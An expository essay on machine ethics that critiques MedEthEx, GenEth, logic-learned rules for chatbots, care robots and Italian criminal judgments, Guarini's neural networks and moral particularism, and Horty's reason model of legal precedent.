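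Hooker and Kim make a stronger objection when they ask what the autonomy score means. They consider the patient who refuses a medicine that would make her a little more comfortable. In the Andersons' analysis, notifying the overseer violates her autonomy, so the system should not do it. Hooker and Kim looked for the justification in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only Buchanan and Brock's expert opinion. Hooker and Kim hold that an action violates someone's autonomy when it interferes with what that person has coherent reasons to do. The patient may prefer that nobody tells the overseer, but telling the overseer doesn't stop her from doing anything. It could violate her autonomy if it made her lose a privilege she planned to use, unless she had given informed consent to that rule when she entered the institution.

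On this view the autonomy scores for both options should be 0. There is then no case for silence, and notifying brings a small benefit without sacrificing anything. The MedEthEx clauses would still rate the two actions as equal, because the differences in favour of notifying are 0, 2 and 0, and the clause that tolerates small losses of benefit covers the comparison in both directions. The ethicists' verdict had come to depend on a score that nobody had defended.

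Hooker and Kim's alternative starts from the reasons for an action. An agent who acts for certain reasons must be able to believe, without being irrational, that those reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch because the shop leaves its display unguarded fails this condition, since the shop would lock the case if everybody did it. Hooker and Kim also require that actions not interfere with other people's plans, and that the agent choose the most beneficial of the actions that remain. They claim that this leaves only matters of fact to human judgment. That claim seems too strong, because they leave the notion of interference unanalysed, assuming it is clear enough in practice. A patient whose plan was to keep her refusal private might well say that notifying the overseer interferes with it.

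The two sides also disagree about what machines should do when ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely differ about what is right. They expect such disputes to be uncommon in the areas where machines will work, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another. When a dispute arises, GenEth can show whether the parties differ over the relevant features, their degrees or their relative importance. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose, and that not choosing is itself a choice. They also note that the Andersons hope machine ethics will help to resolve dilemmas that human ethicists could not.

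The Andersons' policy is workable for an adviser such as MedEthEx, because the program can report that the experts disagree and leave the decision to the doctor. A program that acts, such as EthEl, has no such neutral option. If EthEl makes no decision about notifying the overseer, the overseer hears nothing, just as if it had decided not to notify. The designer could make EthEl call a person whenever the experts disagree, but calling a person is one of the two disputed actions in this dilemma.

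## Chatbot replies and criminal verdicts: learning rules with exceptions

MedEthEx and GenEth compare actions by scores that an ethicist assigns to duties. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, doubt that anyone can grade the importance of a duty on a scale from −2 to 2. Their method uses no scores. Each case consists of facts about what someone said or did and a verdict of "unethical" or "not unethical", and the learner searches for the facts that separate the unethical cases from the others.

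In one application to customer service, a trainer labels sample replies, and a program learns from them the detailed rules that the company's code of conduct leaves out. The program therefore learns the company's own standard, which is narrower than morality in general. One learned rule makes it unethical for an employee to tell a customer something bad about a competitor, even if it is true.

### Six replies to customers

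Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, extended the method to a customer-service chatbot using ILED, a learner that revises its rules as cases arrive. For each unethical reply, ILED stores a detailed rule that lists all the usable facts of the case, but it works with a rule that has fewer conditions. When a counterexample turns up, ILED adds another condition from the stored rule to the working one. The paper works through six cases.

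| Case | Facts about the reply | Verdict | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, with no supporting evidence | unethical | every answer is unethical |
| 2 | Has supporting evidence | not unethical | an answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence |
| 3 | Tells the customer that people get fat without the product; exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | none |
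| 4 | Exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical | a second rule: an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief |
| 5 | Does neither | not unethical | none |
| 6 | Does both | unethical | the second rule already covers this case |

The first rule is far too broad, but it is consistent with case 1. Case 2 contradicts it, so the learner corrects the rule using the only condition available.

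The third step is puzzling because case 3 doesn't mention evidence. If the trainer has to state that evidence is missing, as in case 1, the existing rule doesn't cover case 3, and the learner should have added the second rule immediately. If the program treats unmentioned evidence as missing, the rule covers case 3 but also rules out the replies in cases 4 and 5, which the trainer accepted. Neither reading makes the whole table correct. The choice would matter in a working chatbot, because on the second reading the bot could say almost nothing until someone had recorded supporting evidence.

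Suppose the trainer does have to state it. The designers allowed the rules to use three features: missing evidence, exploiting emotions and spreading a false belief. Three yes-or-no features describe eight kinds of reply. The six verdicts cover four of them, so there are 2^4 = 16 ways to label the other four. But the rules can only list features that count against a reply, so adding a feature can never make an unacceptable reply acceptable. This eliminates all but two of the 16 labelings. Those two differ only on a reply that spreads a false belief without exploiting emotions, which is unacceptable under the second rule.

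Neither rule mentions emotions. The paper says that it is unethical to manipulate customers by deliberately evoking rage, fear or sadness, yet the trainer's verdict on case 4 accepts a reply that exploits emotions, and the rules are consistent with that verdict. A chatbot that frightened customers with well-supported facts would break neither rule. The rules are short and clear enough for a reader to spot this gap, which the program cannot detect.

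The 2019 paper describes its test as a preliminary experiment. The team stored a small set of examples in a database and ran ILED on them. The paper reports no success rate on new replies, and the team had yet to run its planned trial in a real chat.

### Rules that the examples don't support

In the companion paper on answer set rules, Dyoub and colleagues used an older learner, XHAIL, which has to start again from all the examples whenever a new one arrives. This was one of their reasons for moving to ILED. Their main example is a salesperson who praises a product as environmentally friendly when that has no bearing on the customer's question. XHAIL learned this rule from five replies:

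`unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).`

All three unethical replies contain a sensitive slogan and are irrelevant, while the two acceptable replies are relevant and contain no such slogan. Either feature alone would separate the two groups, and XHAIL is supposed to prefer rules with fewer conditions. Requiring both features is sensible and matches what the trainer had in mind, but the five replies do not show that both are needed. To show this, the trainer would have to add a relevant reply with a sensitive slogan and an irrelevant reply without one, and judge both acceptable.

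The team later built this rule into a program that monitors chats and warns staff about violations, described in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, a client asks about a product's features and is told that it is environmentally friendly. The program's background knowledge lists the phrase as a sensitive slogan but has no information about its relevance, so the program assumes that it is irrelevant and classifies the reply as unethical until someone records otherwise. When the program has no rule for a reply, a human expert labels the reply and supplies the facts from which ILED learns a rule. The team had again tried only a very small set of examples and had opened a website to collect more.

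A default of this kind can also protect people. In Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, a care-home resident, Carla, asks a robot to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. The robot's teacher points out that Dave may be diabetic and need it himself. In three of the six training examples, the robot knows that the owner is not diabetic, and taking the insulin is acceptable. In the other three it doesn't know, and taking the insulin is unethical. The learned rule, slightly simplified, is:

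`unethical(takeInsulin, P) :- not notdiabetic(P).`

The robot must leave the insulin alone unless it knows that the owner can spare it. Missing information therefore stops the robot from acting, whereas in the promise example it counted against Ben. But the designers let the rule use only one medical or moral feature, diabetes. Consent doesn't appear in the examples, so the rule permits taking a healthy man's insulin without asking him. Carla's need doesn't appear either, so the rule would forbid taking the insulin even if she were dying and Dave's condition were unknown.

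### Settling conflicts by score

Wang, Li and Bao (2024) point out in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* that ILED fails when two people give opposite verdicts on the same facts. They modified ILED for a chatbot that talks to teenagers about their mental health. In their test scenario, a teenager writes that they are sad and want to die. Some of the people training the chatbot suggest restraining the teenager, and others, some of them malicious, suggest encouragement.

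The modified system scores each candidate rule much as Aleph does, by taking the number of positive examples the rule covers and subtracting the number of examples that conflict with it. If two people recommend restraint and one recommends encouragement, the restraint rule scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the encouragement rule scores 1 − 2 = −1. The system keeps the restraint rule and discards the encouragement rule, along with the example that supports it. When examples have identical descriptions, this scoring amounts to a majority vote.

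In the test, the chatbot learned to restrain a user who wants to die. Wang and colleagues compared this rule with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, and concluded that the rule was ethical. However, the comparison was not part of the learning. If two of the three trainers had been malicious, the chatbot would have learned, under the same score, to encourage the user instead.

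Voting is a reasonable way to filter out occasional mischief or mistakes, but it is less suitable when thoughtful people disagree. Their disagreement may be a sign that the description of the case is missing a feature. GenEth would prompt the ethicist for that feature, whereas a scoring system discards the minority verdict and so loses the sign that something may be missing.

The comparison with other ILP systems involves no moral cases. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds; a perfect score is 1. On five tasks of grouping the words of a sentence into phrases, the new system averaged 0.748 and INSPIRE averaged 0.733. On a task of recognising from video data when two people are meeting, the new system scored 0.85, behind FastLAS but ahead of ILASP3 and OLED. Wang and colleagues took the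 scores of those three systems from earlier papers and left out test sets containing an example they considered wrong, so the ranking is weak evidence.

A separate experiment, more informative about conflicts, used 1,000 video examples with a small proportion of the labels replaced by wrong ones. The system did better than two simpler ways of handling conflicts in ILED, but its F1 score on examples held back from training fell from 0.933 with 0.1% of the labels corrupted to 0.664 with 1%. This drop matters for learning from ethicists' judgments, because ethicists disagree with each other in far more than 1% of cases.

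### Exceptions to exceptions in court

Courts provide a steady supply of real disputes with official verdicts, which the chatbot team lacked. Courts also keep finding exceptions that the written rules omit. *Automated inference of rules with exception from past legal cases using ASP* (Athakravi, Law and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that infers such exceptions from past cases. The example question is whether a seller has deprived a buyer of what the buyer was entitled to. The answer defaults to no when nothing else is known.

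| Case | Facts | Deprived? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goods arrived on time | no |
| 2 | Goods arrived on time but damaged | yes |
| 3 | As in case 2, but the damage was repairable, the buyer set a time for the repair, and the seller met it | no |

A later case can overturn an earlier one if it has all of the earlier case's facts and some more, and the opposite verdict. The additional facts become an exception. Case 2 overturns the default in this way, and case 3 then overturns case 2:

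`not_deprived :- not exception1.`
`exception1 :- on_time, damaged, not exception2.`
`exception2 :- repairable, repair_time_set, repaired_in_time.`

Suppose the goods are damaged but repairable and the buyer sets a time for the repair, but the seller misses it. The second exception doesn't apply, so the first one does, and the program predicts that the seller has deprived the buyer, which seems right.

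The program's prediction is less convincing when goods arrive both damaged and late. The first exception requires the goods to have arrived on time, as they did in case 2, so the program falls back on the default and predicts that the buyer has lost nothing. Arriving on time was only background in case 2, but the method treats every additional fact as a reason for the verdict. The program could correct this prediction only after a court had decided a case of late, damaged goods.

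Athakravi and colleagues proved that the program always gives the answer that their definition of a predicted judgment requires. The program therefore implements the method correctly, but the proof doesn't establish whether the method predicts what courts decide. Their experiments measured running time. The method requires cases with the same facts to have the same verdict, and the team left inconsistent cases to future work.

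### From an Italian verdict to a rule

ILASP is a more general learner for answer set programs. As Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, explain, each of its examples has up to three parts:

- the *inclusions* are statements that must be among the conclusions;
- the *exclusions* are statements that must not be among them;
- the *context* contains facts that apply to this example only.

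The learned rules cover a positive example if, together with the background knowledge and the context, they have at least one answer set that contains all the inclusions and none of the exclusions. Other answer sets may differ, so the rules can leave a question open and still cover the example. A negative example describes a combination that no answer set may contain.

ILASP looks for the shortest program that covers every example. If some examples may be mistaken, the user can give each one a penalty based on their estimate of how much it counts. ILASP then minimises the length of the program plus the penalties for the examples it fails to cover. Length is measured in literals, which are single statements in a rule, with or without "not". For example, ILASP leaves a verdict with a penalty of 3 uncovered if covering it would make the program more than three literals longer. ILASP can also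 learn an order of preference from examples that rank one outcome above another.

Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, use ILASP to learn from Italian criminal judgments. They first encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code by hand. In their rule for snatch theft, R is the offender, V the victim and C the object:

`theft_snatch(R,V) :- theft(R,V,C), res_violence(R,C), not person_violence(R,V).`

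Using force on a handbag makes a theft a snatch theft, or a robbery if the force also reaches the person. Some exceptions are not in the criminal code. In *XAI-LAW Towards a logic programming tool for taking and explaining legal decisions*, a short earlier version, Dovier, Dreossi and Formisano add the condition "not extraordinary" to the rule for theft, so that a policewoman who takes back stolen property is not convicted. They note that this exception would not hold if she proved to be a criminal in disguise.

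The team then encoded past judgments as ILASP examples. The context holds the facts of the case, the inclusions hold the charges and the main points of the verdict, and the exclusions hold whatever must not follow. For a verdict about a slap, the context would state that one person slapped another, and the inclusions would state that this caused damage. From such a judgment, ILASP learned the following rule:

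`damage(R,V) :- slap(R,V), agent(R), agent(V), R != V.`

The rule no longer includes the parties' names, so anyone who slaps someone else causes damage in the legal sense. That alone isn't enough for a conviction, because personal injury in the team's encoding also requires an intention to harm and a resulting illness or wound.

In Italy, past judgments guide the interpretation of the code but do not become part of it. Dovier and colleagues therefore mark each learned rule so that a user can see whether a conclusion rests on the code alone or also on an earlier judgment.

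### How large the search was

The team ran ILASP on five collections of candidate rules, with about 22 judgments for each group of articles and 70 for the largest group. They either wrote the candidates themselves or let ILASP generate them from a list of permitted predicates. (A predicate is the part of a statement that expresses a property or relation, such as `slap` or `damage`.)

| Articles of the code | Source of the candidate rules | Candidate rules | Run time in seconds |
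|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, snatch theft and robbery | written by hand | 11 | 0.196 |
| Beatings and personal injury | written by hand | 21 | 0.240 |
| Eleven articles (70 judgments) | written by hand | 531 | 3.005 |
| Article 583 | generated | 5,418 | 6.075 |
| Beatings and personal injury | generated | 93,996 | 549.576 |

For beatings and personal injury, the run took about 2,300 times as long when ILASP generated the candidates. For the groups with only handwritten candidates, automatic generation would have exceeded the computer's memory because legal language needs so many predicates.

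These figures affect what "learned" means. Dovier and colleagues use the slap rule to illustrate how a person can write a candidate directly into the search space. When the candidates come from such a list, ILASP selects the ones the judgments support, but it can return only rules that a person has already thought of. With 11 candidates for theft and robbery, it can choose among 2^11 = 2,048 combinations. It can leave out a handwritten rule that conflicts with the verdicts, but this is closer to checking a lawyer's proposals than to discovering a principle.

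The paper measures how long ILASP takes to learn rules and how long two other tools take to explain a result, but not how accurately the system predicts verdicts it hasn't seen. Such a test would have been small, with 22 judgments per group, but withholding five and predicting them would have given some indication of whether the rules generalise.

### Is neck pain an illness?

Under the encoded articles, an attacker may be guilty of personal injury for causing an illness, but not for causing only pain. In 2008 Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, classified neck pain as an illness, but in 2022 a court of first instance in Bari held that it was only pain.

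Lawyers have principles for such conflicts. A more specific ruling prevails over a more general one, a higher authority over a lower one, and a later ruling over an earlier one. Dovier and colleagues first tried to rank conflicting judgments by these principles, but here two of them point in opposite directions. The later ruling favours the attacker, and the higher court favours the victim. The team therefore wrote a rule that flags the problem:

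`contradiction("not illness", "illness", I) :- only_pain(I), illness(I).`

If both classifications apply to an injury, the program reports a contradiction and a person has to resolve it. A ranking of the principles would also resolve it, but the encoded judgments don't include one. The score used for the teenagers' chatbot can't decide between the rulings, because each has one case for it and one against it, so both score 0. A second lower-court ruling that agreed with Bari would break the tie, but the score would still ignore the authority of the courts that issued the rulings.

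Judgments can also conflict with the code. In one case, the victim of a snatching was injured. Injuries imply violence against the person, so under the encoded articles the crime is robbery, but the court classified it as snatch theft. The program flags this conflict too, but it can't determine whether the court made a mistake, the articles have an unwritten exception, or the encoding is wrong.

### The judgment inside the predicates

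The chatbot team started from the idea that a seller may exaggerate a product's best features but may not mislead the customer. The learned rule forbids replies that spread a false belief, but it doesn't settle the hard question of where exaggeration ends. The trainer has to answer that when entering the facts, for example by deciding whether "you get fat without our product" is a false belief or hyperbole that no customer takes literally. After that, the verdict follows almost automatically. The predicate "exploits emotions" is similar, because people don't usually say that someone *exploits* a feeling unless they already disapprove.

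The rules can still be useful. Two people may agree more readily on whether a reply is misleading than on whether it is unethical all things considered, and the rule then gives the same verdict on replies described the same way. But whether people do agree needs checking, and the chatbot papers report no test in which two people described the same replies independently.

Legal predicates can leave out just as much. In a 2019 judgment, the Court of Cassation upheld a robbery classification for a man who had gripped elderly victims' heads from behind to keep them still while he removed their earrings. Dovier and colleagues encoded the case in a few facts, stating that the victim owned the earrings, that the offender took, snatched and kept them, and that the earrings adhered to her body at level 4, meaning tightly. The program correctly derives robbery from these facts, but it does so through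 the tightness of the earrings. The facts don't mention the grip on the victim's head, which is the violence the court described, so a rule learned from this encoding could not use the grip as a reason.

The code gives no measure of how closely an object must adhere to the body. When the degree is unknown, the program produces a separate answer set for each level, and new evidence can eliminate some of them. In the team's example, a photograph shows a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist, so they add a constraint that excludes levels below 2. If 4 means tight, this eliminates the loosest levels, which are the ones the photograph supports. The constraint seems to be reversed, and it appears in both versions of the paper. A reader can find such an error because the encoding is legible, but a learner would treat it as part of the law.

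Dovier and colleagues acknowledge that translating legal texts by hand can become a bottleneck. They considered using a language model, but found that ChatGPT missed the legal meaning of adherence. Hand-encoding has another drawback: the people who choose and apply the predicates make many of the judgments that the rules are supposed to capture.

The slap rule shows how to move some of that work to the learner. Two witnesses can usually agree that one person slapped another without first agreeing that it was wrong, and the rule connects this observable fact to the legal notion of damage. A chatbot could likewise use plainer facts, such as what a reply claims, what the evidence supports and what customers believe after reading it, to learn when a reply spreads a false belief. But plainer facts require more predicates, which create more candidate rules, and ILASP already needed nine minutes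 for beatings and personal injury. Choosing among more candidate rules also takes more judged cases.

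## Killing and letting die: a neural network and the objection from particularism

ILASP can return only rules that somebody has written out or permitted in advance, whereas an artificial neural network needs no candidate rules. The network passes a numerical description of a case through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs match the verdicts. The network learns a set of numbers, which nobody can read as a rule.

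In his 2006 paper *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini used such a network to examine a suggestion by Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism. Dancy denies that moral judgment depends on general principles, and he had suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without them.

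### Jack, Jill and 22 training cases

In Guarini's cases, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description adds a motive or a consequence. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that Guarini trained the network on 22 cases. For example, if Jack kills Jill and this saves innocent lives, the act is permissible, but if he makes a lot of money from it, it is not. Guarini then tested the network on 38 more cases, and it was "relatively good" at classifying them. Wallach gives no percentage, so his account doesn't show how much better the network did than guessing.

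The network could also learn a bias based on sex if the training set didn't show Jack and Jill doing the same things and receiving the same verdicts. An ILP designer can prevent this by forbidding rules that name individuals, whereas a network has to learn from examples that the names are irrelevant.

Wallach reports that the network was poor at reclassifying cases and could not produce a principle or a reason for its verdicts. People often revise a verdict by comparing two cases. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, uses an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which music lovers kidnap you and connect you to a famous violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Some people who think that you may disconnect yourself, but that abortion after rape is wrong, change their minds about abortion when they notice how similar the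 situations are. A network that takes in one case and returns one verdict has no step for making such a comparison.

### Pleasure in a cruel act

Dancy's main argument for particularism starts from *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way. Pleasure can also vary in this way. The guests' pleasure is a reason to hold a party, but most people think that a torturer's pleasure in his work makes the torture worse. His pleasure is not a small point in favour of torture that the victim's pain outweighs.

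Ross holds that a promise counts as a reason to act even when other reasons outweigh it. Dancy disagrees, arguing that circumstances can prevent a feature from counting at all, as when someone extracts a promise by threats.

If this is right, rule induction has a problem, because a learner has to assume that a feature counts in new cases as it did in old ones. *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases* (2016) describes the same difficulty for thought experiments, since a particularist can't infer a feature's role in one case from its role in another. MedEthEx's five verdicts settled 11 further cases only on the assumption that more harm or benefit at stake never weakens the reason to try again. A holist would ask what justifies that assumption.

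Holism doesn't rule out principles, though. Pleasure might always count in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering, when it would always count against. According to the encyclopedia, Kant arguably treated happiness like this, as a reason only when morality permits its pursuit. Dancy replies that any principles compatible with holism would be "cosmic accidents". A learner could still use an accidental regularity to predict verdicts as long as it held, but the regularity wouldn't explain them.

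### Learning from finitely many examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that particularism can't explain how anyone learns moral words. People meet a finite number of acts that others call right or wrong, and then apply the words to new acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that people could not do this if right acts had nothing in common except being right, so the other features of those acts must form some pattern that learners pick up.

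One answer is that a pattern need not be a principle. Both sides generally accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other respect, so in theory there is a complete list of all possible right acts, each described in full. Both sides also agree that this list is not a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. A particularist can claim that the real pattern lies somewhere between the list and a short rule, and that experienced people recognise it without being able to state it. Neural networks are attractive to particularists because they store what they learn as connection strengths. Paul Churchland's *Rules* also uses them to model moral knowledge as a skill.

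Being unable to state a rule is weak evidence that there is none, since people can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, therefore asks whether a standard is *surveyable*, meaning short enough for people to reason with consciously. A principle that filled 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes would not be. He points out that a computer might still use such a principle, since the Debian operating system has over 200 million lines of code, which he estimates would fill about 1,000 volumes. Such a principle would answer Jackson, Pettit and Smith but be useless to the doctor who has to defend her decision in court. ILP's advantage in ethics therefore depends on the pattern both existing and being short.

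A pattern that cannot be stated is also hard to tell from a mistake. The Allen Institute for AI trained a language model called Delphi on more than 1.6 million moral judgments. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* reports that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether he should kill one person to save others. Delphi's answer was no for saving one person, yes for 100, and no for 101. The error is easy to spot because only the number changed. If the cases had differed in 20 respects, a defender could have claimed that Delphi was responding to something subtle.

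### Hedged principles

Some philosophers keep principles but build exceptions into them. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and *that's it*, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong under privileged conditions. These conditions may fail because a murderer at the door is asking where his intended victim is, which gives a stronger reason to lie. They may also fail because the players of a game have agreed to deceive each other, so the usual objection to lying no longer applies.

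Holton's version is close to a rule with negation as failure:

`wrong(A) :- lie(A), not superseded(lie, A).`

The rule has content only if further rules specify what supersedes lying. Otherwise it fits any set of verdicts, because one can say that lying is superseded in any case that doesn't fit. Holton thinks that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. An ILP system always returns a finite set, so on his view its list of exceptions will never be complete.

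### Two cases that share a feature

The dispute corresponds exactly to one in the design of a learner. GenEth assigns each feature a duty either to maximise or to minimise it. Suppose an ethicist gives it two invented cases. In the first, a host can choose whether to play music that the guests would enjoy. In the second, a prison is going to flog a man, and the governor can choose whether to let spectators who enjoy floggings watch through a one-way window. The man would suffer equally either way and would never know about the spectators. Each score below is the preferred action's score minus the other action's.

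| Case | Preferred action | Pleasure | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | play music | 1 | 0 |
| Flogging | admit no spectators | −1 | 0 |

A duty to maximise pleasure gives the wrong answer about the flogging, and a duty to minimise it gives the wrong answer about the party. Adding bounds on suffering doesn't help, because reversing the party case gives (−1, 0), the same as the flogging case. Any rule that gets one case right must therefore get the other wrong. The flogging makes pleasure a reason against an option, but it is common to both options, so it disappears when the program subtracts one option's scores from the other's.

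Once GenEth flagged the contradiction, the ethicist could replace pleasure with two features, innocent pleasure to maximise and malicious pleasure to minimise, and the two cases would no longer conflict. But then no feature counts for an action in one case and against an action in another, and the person describing the cases has to decide which pleasures are malicious.

A learner that allows exceptions, like those used for chatbots and court cases, can keep a single feature for pleasure:

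`better(A,B) :- more_pleasure(A,B), not enjoys_suffering(A).`
`better(A,B) :- more_pleasure(B,A), enjoys_suffering(B).`

The first rule favours the music, and the second favours the flogging without spectators.

This flexibility enlarges the hypothesis space. Suppose a learner judges acts one at a time by four yes-or-no features: pleasure, cruelty and two others. These describe 16 kinds of act. If each feature always counts for or always counts against an act, and the learner knows which, there are 168 ways to label the 16 kinds as acceptable or unacceptable. If the learner must also consider that pleasure may count against cruel acts, there are 223. If any feature may count for or against an act depending on the others, there are 65,536, and even verdicts on 15 kinds of act do not determine the verdict on the sixteenth.

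A learner can therefore handle one specified exception easily, but unlimited holism makes learning impossible, which is, in brief, Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument. Dancy's holism is more limited, since he allows that features can have a default direction, which other features may reverse. A learner could start from such defaults, but it would also need some limit on the exceptions, such as a preference for short rules.

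Sometimes a feature seems to have stopped counting against an act when it has only been outweighed. In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), Guarini imagines a large man stuck in the mouth of a cave with many people trapped behind him, where killing him is permissible because nothing else will save them. Guarini infers that killing still counts against the act but is outweighed, because the case is much more like one in which they must gravely wound him than one in which they only have to ask him to squeeze harder. The verdict "permissible" would also fit if killing had stopped counting against the act, so a learner needs another case to separate the two interpretations, such as one where either killing or wounding the man would free everyone. If killing had stopped counting, there would be no reason to prefer wounding him.

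### Inside the later network

Guarini later trained a larger version on 59 cases and tested it on 267. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, which gives 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. The network receives each case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, 24 context units store a copy of the hidden units' values and feed it back, so the network builds up a representation of the whole case from "Jill", "kills", "Jack" and "in self-defence". This sequential processing can make a verdict depend on the order of the facts. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, found that a network prone to such order effects learned better and tolerated noise better than one that was not.

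The training set included four cases in which killing someone frees the agent from an imposed burden, all impermissible, and four in which allowing someone to die does so, all permissible. The test set had 33 cases of each kind, and the network classified all 66 the same way as the training cases.

Guarini then tested how separate features contribute. The network classified a bare killing, with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input and kept the freedom from a burden, the output was "permissible". He concludes that killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts for it, which is better evidence for general standards than for Dancy's view. The first result is less striking than it sounds, because his training method supplied verdicts while the description was still incomplete. This may have come close to training the network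 on bare killings, which he says he never did directly.

His other evidence comes from the network's 24 hidden units, whose values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space where similar cases lie near each other. One case, a killing that frees Jill from a burden, nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy, lies closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classifies it as impermissible. Guarini suggests that something similar may happen in people who change their minds about abortion. He measures closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group of cases spreads in each direction, and acknowledges that another measure might give a different result. He did not build the further process that would use this closeness to revise a verdict.

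The experiments support part of what Dancy suggested, since the network extended verdicts to new combinations of features without anyone giving it a moral rule. They also show that a network can learn something regular without an explicit rule. In general, killing and revenge moved cases towards "impermissible", while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved them towards "permissible".

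But Guarini supplied the verdicts. If each feature always counts for an act or always counts against it in those verdicts, a network trained on them will tend to reproduce that pattern. A network with hidden units can also learn that pleasure counts in favor of a party but against a flogging, if its training cases include enough of both. Either result would reflect the labels, and particularists and their opponents disagree partly about whether those labels are correct.

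Guarini also chose the vocabulary of two agents, two actions, six motives and eight consequences. Particularists think that much of moral skill consists in noticing which details of a situation matter, and Guarini did this for the network before training began. The network doesn't settle what counts as a principle either. If the context units connect to every hidden unit, as is usual in this design, the network has 8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24 = 792 connection weights. These would fit on a few pages and determine nearly everything about its verdicts, but nobody could use them to explain to Jill why she may not kill Jack.

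## Precedents: how a decided case sets or changes a priority

Guarini trained his network on verdicts alone. A judge in a common-law country, where earlier decisions bind later ones, also gives a reason, which helps determine which later cases the decision applies to. The philosopher John Horty based his formal account of precedent, the *reason model*, on this practice. In this model, a judge who decides a case ranks the reason for the decision above the losing side's reasons in that case. A later judge may decide either way, provided that the rankings from all the decisions, including the new one, don't contradict each other.

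The model can apply outside courts, because it requires only two possible verdicts, features that favour one or the other, and people whose decisions others agree to respect.

### What a precedent consists of

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents a precedent as a triple (*s*, *X*, *x*), where *s* is the set of features present in the case, *X* is the judge's reason, and *x* is the winning side. The reason is a set of features from *s* that favour the winner and that the judge considers enough to outweigh all the features favouring the other side. In this model, each feature favours the same side in every case where it occurs, an assumption particularists would dispute.

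Let *L* be a set of features that favour the losing side and *W* a set that favour the winning side. The precedent ranks *W* above *L*, written *L* < *W*, when

- all the features in *L* were present in the case; and
- *W* includes all the features in the judge's reason.

The first condition holds because the reason prevailed over all the losing features together, and so over any part of them. The second reflects the assumption, also built into MedEthEx's lower bounds, that further support never weakens a reason. A collection of precedents is inconsistent if one gives *L* < *W* and another gives *W* < *L*. A judge may add a decision only if the collection stays consistent.

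A precedent therefore settles a new case when the judge's reason is also present in the new case and the losing side has no feature there that it lacked in the precedent. If the losing side does have an additional feature, a judge can point to it to *distinguish* the precedent, as lawyers put it.

### A promise, an emergency and two variations

Suppose two features favour keeping an appointment with a friend: the agent promised to come, and the friend badly needs the agent there. Two others favour helping someone else: there is an emergency, and the agent owes that person gratitude.

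The first case is Ben's choice between his promise and the accident. There are no precedents yet, so the judge can decide either way. The judge decides that Ben should go to the accident because of the emergency. This decision sets the priority {promise} < {emergency}.

Eva faces the same choice, but her friend needs her to drive him to a hospital appointment. Ben's case involved no such need, so the judge can again decide either way, but Ben's case still limits the reasons the judge can cite. If the judge decides that Eva should keep her promise and cites only the promise, the decision ranks {emergency} < {promise} and contradicts Ben's case. The judge can instead cite the promise and the friend's need together, which gives {emergency} < {promise, need}.

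Farid's situation is like Eva's, except that the injured person once saved his life. The friend's need keeps Ben's case from settling Farid's, and the gratitude keeps Eva's from settling it. The judge decides that Farid should go to the accident, citing the emergency and the gratitude together.

If the agent has always made a promise and has at least one reason to go elsewhere, six situations are possible. Ben's case settles two of them and leaves four open. Eva's case leaves three open, and Farid's leaves two:

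| Reasons to go elsewhere | Promise only | Promise and friend's need |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency** | go (Ben) | keep the promise (Eva) |
| **Gratitude** | open | open |
| **Emergency and gratitude** | go (follows from Ben) | go (Farid) |

MedEthEx's principle produced an answer for every refusal, including those its training cases did not settle, whereas the reason model produces no answer about gratitude alone until someone decides such a case.

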